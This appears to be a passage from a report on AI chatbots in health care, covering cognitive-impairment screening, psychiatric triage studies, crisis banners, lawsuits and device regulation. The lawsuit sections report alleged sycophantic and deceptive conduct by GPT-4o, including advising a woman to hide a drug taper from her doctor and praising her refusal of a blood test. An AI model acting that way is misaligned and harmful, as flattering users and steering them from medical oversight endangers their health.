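A larger study, published in *JAMA Neurology* in June 2026, tested screening without any extra interview. Colonel and colleagues trained software on short segments of recorded primary care visits to recognise cognitive impairment from the sound of the patient's speech. EMJ's *Acoustic Analysis Shows Promise for Cognitive Impairment Screening* reports that the patients were at least 55 and had no recorded diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment. They were therefore much more like the people a screening programme would test than diagnosed patients are.

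The researchers developed the software with 787 patients and tested the best version, based on OpenAI's speech model Whisper, on 179 others. The reference standard was the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a roughly ten-minute test of memory, attention and other skills. Medical Dialogues' *Voice Analysis During Primary Care Visits May Help Detect Undiagnosed Cognitive Impairment* gives a sensitivity of 68.2% and a specificity of 63.6%. The AUC was 0.733, and the software did about equally well for patients at a separate site in Chicago (0.727).

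*Assessing Cognitive Status With Acoustics* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports an overall accuracy of about 73%, but that figure appears to be the AUC. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, has to lie between the sensitivity and the specificity, so it can't have been above 68.2%, the higher of the two.

If 100 of 1,000 patients were impaired, the software would flag 68 of them and 328 of the other 900. About one in six people flagged would be impaired. The researchers suggest using the software to decide who should take a short test such as the MoCA. In this example, 396 people would take the test instead of 1,000, but 32 people with impairment would not be offered it unless someone noticed a problem in another way.

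Reported figures for other systems are much better. *DiAbot* cites an LLM chatbot with 85% sensitivity and 88% specificity for early dementia. Such figures can be compared with Colonel and colleagues' results only if the participants were also undiagnosed patients from ordinary clinics.

### Asking general chatbots for a diagnosis

People can also give a general chatbot a transcript and ask what is wrong with the speaker. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a test in which Balamurali and Chen gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard transcripts of 71 people describing a picture. Bard recognised 89% of the people with Alzheimer's disease, but also gave that diagnosis to about 60% of the healthy people. GPT-4 answered "unsure" for more than half of the people with Alzheimer's. Both models are now very old.

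In *Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification* (2025), Lin, Rasool and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on three existing collections of transcripts. The collections covered 715 people with aphasia and 352 without it, 34 autistic people and 44 controls, and 56 people with depression or related conditions and 133 controls. The chatbots had to sort people whose diagnoses the researchers already knew, without interviewing anyone.

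In one approach, the researchers uploaded a whole collection and asked the chatbot to classify every person in it. In the other, the chatbot wrote a program to classify them, usually one that counted words and learned which were associated with the diagnosis. The researchers ran the program on their own computers and asked the chatbot to improve it until the results stopped getting better. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with both approaches, but report results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet only with the second.

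The table shows the share of people classified correctly. The first column of figures shows the score from giving everyone the most common answer in each collection.

| Collection | Same answer for everyone | Chatbot's own diagnosis | Chatbot's program | Earlier machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aphasia | 67% | 49–57% | 61–84% | 79% |
| Autism | 56% | 42–60% | 62–74% | 76% |
| Depression and related conditions | 70% | 33–62% | 61–68% | 86% |

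Only o3's direct diagnosis of autism did better than giving everyone the same answer. The chatbots often seemed not to have assessed the transcripts. Some produced ratings in a repeating sequence, such as 3, 2, 1, 0, or gave identical ratings to different people. Adding a clinical checklist, such as the Autism Spectrum Quotient, made little difference, partly because the transcripts often lacked the information needed to fill it in.

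Writing a program worked better for aphasia, where o3's program was right 84% of the time and did better than the earlier research. For depression, none of the programs beat giving everyone the same answer. The comparison with earlier work is only approximate because some of those studies used different data. For instance, the earlier autism study added controls from another collection. That study's model had a specificity of 20%, so it wrongly flagged four out of five people without autism.

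Lin and colleagues acknowledge that uploading hundreds of transcripts in one file was a poor way to use these chatbots. A current model that read one transcript at a time would probably do better. But a transcript contains only part of what clinicians need to diagnose autism. They also need to know about the person's early development and behaviour in different situations.

### Hearing, accent, education and language

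Ordinary speech can easily look like a disorder. In Lin and colleagues' study, nearly all the healthy people whom the programs classified as having aphasia had used filler words or repeated themselves, as most people do when they are tired, nervous or thinking about what to say.

A second-language speaker who didn't know the English words "harbour" and "granddaughter" could give the same answer as the man in the invented example, and the model would still estimate a 60% probability of impairment. People with little schooling may use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences without having lost any ability. The relevant sign of dementia is a change from how the person used to speak, which a single recording can't show.

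Someone with hearing loss may mishear a question and give an irrelevant answer, which can look like confusion, or ask the chatbot to repeat it, which can look like forgetfulness. Speech-recognition software can transcribe the wrong words when a speaker has an unfamiliar accent. It may also leave out "um" and repeated words, which are part of the evidence a language-based test uses.

The reference standard can be biased in similar ways. The MoCA adds a point for people with 12 years of education or less, which corrects only crudely for the effect of schooling on the score. If the test still wrongly labels some less educated people as impaired, software trained on its results may learn to do the same.

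The studies provide little evidence on how large these errors are. The Emory patients averaged 15.6 years of education, and the study accepted only people who could hear and speak well enough for an interview, with hearing aids if necessary. The Emory study was entirely in English, and the LUMEN study requires carers to have basic English literacy. A tool could work well for these participants but fail for many of the people who already find it hardest to get a diagnosis.

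### The harm of a false alarm

A person wrongly told they may have dementia might stop driving, give up work or let relatives take over their money. They may also wait months for an appointment and then have brain scans or a lumbar puncture to collect spinal fluid. If the result came from a chatbot at home, there may be no nurse to offer a short memory test before those tests.

According to Psychiatric News, early detection also lets doctors treat other illnesses, change medicines that may be impairing the person's thinking, and start therapies that can slow the decline. But the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, has found too little evidence to recommend testing all older adults for dementia, even with established tests.

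The wording of the result can reduce the harm. In the example of 1,000 patients, "Your speech shows signs of dementia" would be wrong for about five out of six people flagged, but it would be reasonable to tell all of them "We'd like to check your memory and hearing."

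## Do chatbots recognise a psychiatric emergency?

Recent chatbots recognise most psychiatric emergencies when a single message contains everything a clinician would need to know. In a test of 15 models, run mostly in March 2026, they missed 5.5% of the emergencies and rated 61% of the milder cases as more urgent than they were. Chatbots are less reliable when the danger emerges during a long conversation or the person turns down help. The software that displays crisis messages can fail even when the chatbot's own reply is reasonable.

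### Telling distress from danger

Someone who writes "I can't do this any more" may be fed up with a job or close to suicide, and a clinician asks questions to find out which. The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used set of such questions, distinguishes a wish not to wake up from thoughts of killing oneself, and both from an intention to act.

In *VERA-MH*, a safety test for chatbots, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) separate detecting a possible risk from confirming it with questions. The chatbot should then guide the person to human care. They point out that people may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing, or indirectly, after many turns. A related study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), therefore used simulated users who varied in how openly they disclosed their thoughts. Every conversation ended with a reply from the chatbot, so that it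 could respond to a late disclosure.

Many psychiatric emergencies don't involve suicide. A man in a manic episode may be giving away his savings, and an elderly woman with delirium may be wandering near a road. The man is more likely to ask a chatbot for help with a business plan than to ask whether he is ill, so the chatbot has to detect a danger he doesn't see.

### The reply and the alarm can fail separately

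The LLM writes the reply, but many services also run a separate detector that checks the conversation for signs of a crisis. If it finds any, it may display a helpline number or block the reply. The LLM can give good advice while the detector misses the danger, or the detector can put a helpline number above a harmful reply. A test that scores only one won't reveal a failure in the other. *VERA-MH*, for example, scores the chatbot's text but not pop-ups.

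Detectors can also react to the wrong cues. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm written by clinicians. One model returned no text in 7.5% of the conversations, which the researchers attribute to a safety filter. The rate was 34.2% when the user became increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning suicide.

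A reply can be harmful even if it includes a helpline number. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a conversation with a simulated teenage girl in which Grok 4.3 gave her two crisis lines and validated her harmful beliefs in the same reply.

### Fifteen chatbots, one message each

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of psychiatric triage. It used 112 vignettes covering problems such as depression, psychosis, eating disorders and delirium. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked each one. Each of four urgency levels had 28 vignettes: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care now.

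Claude Opus 4.6 turned each vignette into a message from the patient or someone close to them. Each chatbot received one message per vignette and had to choose a triage level. Six of the 1,680 trials produced no usable answer. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

| Model | Emergencies missed | Milder cases rated too urgent |
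|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 8 of 28 | 58% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 of 28 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 28 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 28 | 48% |
| Grok 3 | 2 of 25 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 28 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 28 | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 1 of 26 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 28 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 28 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 28 | 76% |
| Mistral Large | 0 of 28 | 75% |
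| GPT-5 | 0 of 28 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 of 28 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 28 | 57% |

*The last column combines the three lower levels.*

Two models accounted for 14 of the 23 missed emergencies. The other models missed 2.5% of emergencies. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, but not always. Llama 4 Maverick rated most routine cases as too urgent and some emergencies as not urgent enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-triaged as often as Llama but missed no emergencies.

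The chatbots did worst on cases that needed assessment within a week. They rated 80.4% of these too urgent, and four models got none right. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the models mostly ranked the cases in a sensible order but set the cutoffs between urgency levels in the wrong places. When the researchers adjusted the cutoffs for each model, average accuracy on reworded messages rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no model missed more emergencies. They used the same cases for the adjustment and the test, so the gain might be smaller with new patients.

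The chatbots also had to rate their confidence, and they rated it high for all 23 missed emergencies. But 95.6% of all the ratings were high, so they were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Which emergencies they missed

All 23 errors came from nine vignettes, and suicide was not the main risk in any of them. Seven chatbots missed the emergency when a person with severe panic had eaten too little for five days, had hardly slept and could not stay safe alone. Five missed it when a person with advanced dementia and delirium was refusing food, fluids and essential medicine. The chatbots often described the danger correctly, then chose the lower level because the person had no suicidal plan or wasn't violent.

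Llama 4 Maverick chose "24 to 48 hours" for a person who had tried to force their way into a home with a hunting knife, was hearing voices giving commands and still intended to attack. Some other errors may be labelling mistakes. For example, two chatbots recommended immediate hospital care for a confused man with hypothermia but still picked the lower urgency level.

The correct answers are also open to dispute. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes independently, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Among the cases that at least 75% of clinicians rated as emergencies, the chatbots missed 8.1%. Few of the raters may have been specialists, since the study recorded only one as a psychiatrist and had no clear specialty for 38. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, whose chatbot, Copilot, was not tested.

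### Why a complete message is an easier test

Half the messages in this study were longer than 564 words. Each had to contain every fact needed to choose the right level, and to end by asking whether the person needed medical help and how soon. The chatbot was not allowed to ask questions. A real person with severe panic might write only "I can't calm down and I haven't slept", and the chatbot would then have to find out whether they were eating, were alone and felt safe.

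The wording of the task made less difference. In a second test, the researchers removed the four levels and asked for one sentence of advice, and the chatbots still recognised 96.2% of emergencies. But the chatbots were again given all the facts. Models did much worse in Ravenda and colleagues' simulated consultations, where they had to ask for the facts.

A chatbot also has to detect when information is missing. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians interviewed simulated patients and marked half the items on the assessment form as unclear or not addressed. An LLM was more likely than the clinicians to give a definite answer. This could be dangerous when assessing suicide risk, because "no plan" and "nobody asked about a plan" call for different next steps.

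### ChatGPT Health's crisis banner

The January 2026 test of ChatGPT Health also examined when the product displays its "Help is available" banner, which links to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One case in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* was a 27-year-old man who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks and had thought about an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results.

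With or without the results, the chatbot itself told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable. Normal blood tests don't show whether someone is in danger of suicide. They may have made the detector treat the message more like an ordinary medical question, but the researchers couldn't examine how the detector works.

The researchers then added five scenarios, including a 41-year-old who wished not to wake up, a 34-year-old with thoughts of suicide after losing a job, a 45-year-old who had such thoughts while drinking at night, and a 22-year-old frightened by a first thought of self-harm. Each of the seven scenarios had two versions, making 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for four vignettes and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

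Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". A person who describes how they would harm themselves is usually in more danger, but the banner appeared for only one of the six vignettes in which the patient had a method in mind, compared with three of the other eight. With so few vignettes, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the study provides strong evidence that the banner was unreliable but much weaker evidence that it favoured people at lower risk.

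OpenAI also told Healthcare Brew that the test did not reflect real conversations, but that doesn't explain why laboratory results would remove a crisis banner. The company said it continuously updates the model, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns*. The result for the 27-year-old dates from 9 to 11 January, so the banner may behave differently now.

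Even rare failures could affect many people. OpenAI estimates that more than 1 million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Medical Economics.

### When the danger emerges over many turns

For *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (2026), Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, into transcripts at different points, up to 200 turns in. They asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal ones. They scored the answers using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls as misses or false alarms increase.

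The models' scores fell as the conversation before the statement got longer, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. But eight of the nine commercial models still did better than the clinicians at 200 turns. The content of the conversation also affected the models' scores. Repeating the instructions restored most of the lost performance in the therapy transcripts, which suggests that the models had been following the original instructions less closely.

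Recognising the danger is only the start. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended outside help, in 99.7% of conversations in its first reply. After that they differed enormously:

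| Model | Average number of refusals before it stopped recommending outside help |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.01 |

A high count of repeated recommendations isn't necessarily better. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about their safety in 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation after a refusal but asked about safety in nearly every reply. The count also ended at the first reply without a recommendation, so a chatbot that paused to listen before making the recommendation again would be counted as having stopped.

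The chatbots rarely asked why a user had refused help, which is harder to defend. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help after a refusal, only 2% asked what was stopping them. Someone may refuse to call a crisis line because they fear the police will come or because a previous call went badly, and repeating the number doesn't address either concern. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one gave up sooner.

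The conversations in *DistressBench* were shorter, usually with three messages from the user. Models met 68.5% of the clinicians' weighted criteria in these conversations, compared with 74.2% when the user sent only one message. Rein and colleagues can't tell why, because the longer cases may have been harder. They also scored only the last reply, so a helpline number given earlier didn't count.

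The clearest finding was that models missed at least one action that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a suitable crisis service, in 35.3% of the conversations where they met every criterion for recognising a crisis. These omissions were usually less serious than the figure suggests. In a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% offered some route to human help, though not always in the final reply.

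Judd and Vaz (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model, became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk accumulated. A person could take this as rejection.

These studies measured different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the 5.5% from the single-message test. Together they suggest that current models usually recognise an explicit statement of suicidal intent, but do less well with less obvious emergencies, in long conversations and after the first offer of help.

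### What must happen after a positive screen

A general chatbot usually has no clinician to alert, so users have to call for help themselves. But Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide called it.

A clinic that screens patients can do more, and has to plan for it before the first patient answers. The ninth question of the PHQ-9 covers everything from a passing thought of being better off dead to repeated thoughts of self-harm. A positive answer should therefore lead straight to questions about intention, plans and whether the person is safe now. This is one possible protocol, with response times chosen as examples:

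| What the person reports | What the tool does at once | Who responds, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A wish to be dead, but no thoughts of suicide | Gives a crisis line number and explains who will call | A clinician calls the same day, or the next morning if the clinic is closed |
| Thoughts of suicide, but no plan or intention | Does the same and asks whether someone can stay with them | A clinician calls within an hour or two; an on-call clinician takes over at night |
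| A plan, an intention to act, or an attempt already made | Tells them to call emergency services now | An on-call clinician phones within minutes, at any hour, and sends emergency services if necessary |

The alert should go to a named person who has to acknowledge it, with a second person as backup. An email sent to a shared inbox on Friday night could go unread until Monday. The clinic should also collect the patient's phone number and current location at the start. If someone reports a plan and then stops replying, the clinician should still call. A clinic without night cover should either limit this screening to staffed hours or arrange for a crisis service to take the alerts.

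False alarms increase the number of alerts that people must review. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* tested a crisis detector on 178 messages. It caught 83% of the 104 crisis messages and wrongly flagged about 2 of the 74 others. If only 100 of 10,000 messages came from people in crisis, the same detector would catch 83 of them, miss 17 and raise about 270 false alarms. Reviewers would have to check more than 350 alerts quickly enough to help the people who sent those 83 messages.

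There is little evidence on how well services respond after a chatbot passes a user to a clinician. The multi-turn studies used scripts, simulated users or existing transcripts, so they couldn't measure how soon anyone responded. In Mittal and colleagues' tests of three WhatsApp health chatbots, the simulated conversation could end as soon as the chatbot handed over to a clinician, which is when a real patient would start waiting for a reply.

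## What harms have been reported, and which rules apply?

Doctors have described a few patients who were harmed after following a chatbot's advice, and other patients and families have sued OpenAI over injuries and deaths. No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT's medical advice caused the harm in those suits, and nobody knows how common such harm is. Which medical device rules apply to a product depends largely on what the company says it is for. So ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people ask about their health, can face fewer medical rules than a symptom checker with far fewer users.

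### Injuries that doctors have documented

ChatGPT Health's wrong advice about asthma in the triage test harmed nobody because the patient was fictional. A lawsuit concerns a real person but gives only one side's account. A case report by the doctors who treated the person is better evidence of the injury, though they may not know exactly what the chatbot wrote.

In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a case of bromide poisoning in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. He stayed for three weeks.

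The man was certainly poisoned, but the chatbot's part in it is less certain because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer the man received may have been about something other than food.

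A 2024 report in *Wiener klinische Wochenschrift* describes a 63-year-old man who had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke. ChatGPT's explanation of his symptoms reassured him, and he waited before going to hospital.

### The pastor with a pulmonary embolism

On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. His lawyers set out his allegations in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

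Winters started using GPT-4o for everyday questions in June 2024. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek care and told him to consult a professional. In February 2025 he asked about a prostate test. According to the complaint, ChatGPT interpreted the result without telling him to see a doctor, then offered to help with a treatment plan. He later uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. Winters alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and that it gave fewer disclaimers as the conversations grew longer.

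In the summer of 2025 he was having dizzy spells. ChatGPT allegedly advised him to rest in a recliner and told him that his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it called this "not something dangerous". Within a day, on 13 July, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it. Groin pain can come from a clot in a leg or pelvic vein, and the clot can travel to the lungs.

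OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). He added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. OpenAI rolled back an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in spring 2025, before the embolism, and retired the model in February 2026.

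The chat logs record what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't establish how Winters would have acted without it. OpenAI could argue that he might have stayed at home anyway, because he had been unhappy with his doctors since 2022, when, by his account, they largely dismissed his symptoms. According to the complaint, however, his relatives urged him to get medical care and ChatGPT persuaded him he didn't need it.

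Winters wants damages and a court order that would make ChatGPT end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. Ending the conversation could do harm if a frightened person still had questions about how to get that help. Winters also asked the court to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health until outsiders had audited its safety. OpenAI opened the product to all American adults the day after he sued.

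The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes the case as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as medical advice, because the family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, had already sued OpenAI in May. They allege that ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested that he could add Benadryl, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

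### The woman who stopped her epilepsy drug

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old from Seattle, sued OpenAI and Altman in the same court on 27 October. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) summarises their complaint. Wan took 400 mg of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. Amazon had told her it was eliminating her job, and she worried that the drug would affect her speech in interviews.

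Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to cut the dose to zero over about 25 days, starting on 16 January 2026. It allegedly advised her not to mention the plan at a doctor's appointment on 29 January. She declined a blood test that would have measured the drug, and GPT-4o praised her decision.

WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports further allegations that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions and described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery. WPXI also cites The New York Times, which found that Wan raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times in her chat logs. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not.

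Wan died on about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, compared with a laboratory range of 3 to 14.

The low level is consistent with the account of the taper, but it doesn't prove that the taper killed her. SUDEP kills about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, including some who take their medication as prescribed. However, convulsive seizures greatly increase the risk, and stopping an effective drug can bring them back.

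The American label for lamotrigine recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks. The original schedule took longer, so it might have passed a simple safety check. But the label doesn't cover whether a particular patient should stop the drug. If the allegations are true, the most dangerous advice was to hide the plan from the doctor, who could have answered that question.

Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after Wan died. Her parents' claims include negligence, product liability and wrongful death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida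 man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Winters makes the same argument. Both cases are at an early stage.

Many other suits over GPT-4o are now coordinated in a single proceeding in San Francisco (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*). It covered twelve cases in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026) and 33 by 1 December (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The original twelve allege psychological harm, such as worsening delusions or encouragement of suicide, so the total is not a count of injuries from wrong medical advice. Coordination simplifies the work before trial and does not decide whether the claims are valid.

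### Why ECRI ranked chatbots first

ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. It said that patients and clinicians increasingly rely on general chatbots, although nobody has validated these products for medical use and regulators don't treat them as medical devices. Their confident tone also makes mistakes hard to notice.

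In one of ECRI's examples, it asked a chatbot whether the pad used in electrosurgery could go over a patient's shoulder blade, and the chatbot wrongly said yes. Electrosurgical tools cut tissue with an electric current, which leaves the body through this pad. Following the chatbot's advice could burn the patient. ECRI also reported that chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts.

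The ranking reflects expert judgement rather than a count of injuries. ECRI considers how severe and widespread a hazard is, how hard it is to recognise and whether hospitals can prevent it, so a hazard can come first without having hurt the most people.

### Why nobody knows how often harm occurs

To calculate a rate of harm, researchers need to know how many people use chatbots for health advice and how many of them are injured by it. According to OpenAI, 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If one in a million of them came to serious harm each week, there would be about 15,600 cases a year, compared with about 156 if it were one in 100 million. Either number of cases could lead to a few dozen lawsuits, so researchers can't work out the rate from the lawsuits alone.

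Medical device makers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when their product may have caused a death or serious injury. Companies whose chatbots aren't medical devices don't have to. Doctors might not ask whether a patient consulted a chatbot, and hospital records have no standard place for the answer. If someone dies at home after bad advice, the only record of that advice may be on their locked phone.

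Cases where a chatbot helped are just as hard to count. A person who goes to hospital because a chatbot recognised a stroke has no reason to sue, and the hospital records the stroke but not the chatbot's role. Even a complete list of injuries would not show whether chatbots do more harm than good. Researchers would have to compare similar people with and without access, or link conversations to medical records. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella persuaded more than a thousand people to donate their ChatGPT histories, so a study that also asked for medical records might be feasible.

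### When American law treats a chatbot as a device

Under American law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA can infer this intent from the product's label, its advertising and the company's other statements. OpenAI's statement that its health product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" therefore supports the case that the product isn't a medical device, but the FDA could still find that it is.

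In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

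A chatbot that advises patients fails the third condition, however accurate it is. The exemption relies on a trained reader to check the reasoning, which most patients can't do. A doctor, for example, might notice that a plan to stop lamotrigine included no replacement drug. Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption is a device only if it has a medical purpose, and the FDA can choose not to enforce its rules against low-risk products.

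The FDA published new guidance on decision support software in January 2026. The 2022 version expected exempt software to offer a professional several options. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules when software gives only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The exemption still doesn't cover software for patients.

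The FDA released new guidance on wellness products at the same time. It covers low-risk products that encourage healthy living and make no claim to diagnose or treat a disease. It now includes some wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, if the maker presents them only for wellness. A chatbot that suggests a regular bedtime could qualify, but one that tells a user their insomnia is probably a sign of depression would be unlikely to.

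On 6 November 2025 the FDA's digital health advisers met to discuss generative AI in mental health. The agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health. It asked the advisers to consider a hypothetical LLM therapist for adults with depression, first on prescription and then in riskier versions, such as one that people could buy without seeing a doctor. The advisers, whose advice doesn't bind the FDA, discussed what evidence it should require and how a product should respond to suicidal users. They stressed human oversight and monitoring after launch.

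### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU law also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but has no equivalent exemption for software that advises professionals. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, which means an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a person's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

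The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need this outside assessment, and separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. The Act set deadlines of August 2026 and August 2027 for these duties, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025.

The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), likewise asks whether software has a medical purpose. Great Britain still uses classes from older European rules, which put some software in the lowest class, where the maker can declare its own compliance. The government plans to move more software into higher classes. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in health care.

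### Three products, different treatment

These are the likely results for three kinds of product:

| Product | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot with no medical claims | Probably not regulated as a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Symptom checker for the public | Can be a device, but the FDA generally doesn't enforce its rules against simple ones | A device, usually class IIa or higher | A device, in some cases in the lowest class |
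| Depression screener that gives patients a result | Probably a device; enforcement depends on how it works | A device, usually class IIa or higher | A device if it is meant to detect the disorder |

Under its policy on apps, the US FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements on software that matches common symptoms to possible conditions or recommends a type of health facility. The agency wrote that description with questionnaires and checklists in mind. A chatbot that combines symptoms, blood tests and medical records to suggest one diagnosis fits it less easily.

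Whether a depression screener qualifies for the American exemption depends partly on its method. A clinician can easily check HopeBot's PHQ-9 total against the answers, so a version for clinicians might qualify, although an LLM still interprets the patient's replies. Aiberry's estimate from spoken answers is harder to check, and the FDA might also regard the recording as a signal. In the UK, Limbic Access, the NHS referral chatbot, obtained a class IIa certificate in 2023.

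The general chatbot can do much of what the other two products do. ChatGPT, for example, will usually go through the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire if a user asks. Regulators would treat a company that sold this as a depression test very differently from one that merely allowed it. This approach avoids regulating every program that can discuss an illness, including search engines, but leaves the most widely used products with the least medical oversight.

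### State laws and liability

Several American states have passed laws on medical AI, especially for mental health. Since August 2025, an Illinois law has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as notes and scheduling, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The law also prohibits therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states, which could rule out some tools that estimate depression from the voice.

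Utah allows mental health chatbots, but a 2025 law requires suppliers to tell users that they are talking to AI and bars suppliers from selling users' identifiable health information. A draft bill from November 2026 covers disclosure and liability but is not yet binding. Disclosure alone would probably not have helped Winters or Wan, since both knew they were using ChatGPT. Liability rules could affect a company's decisions earlier, because they determine who pays when advice causes an injury.

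Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI systems from implying that they hold a health professional's licence or that a licensed person is providing the care. The law took effect after Winters' embolism but about two weeks before Wan's taper allegedly began. Licensing boards enforce it, so it doesn't clearly give families a new right to sue.

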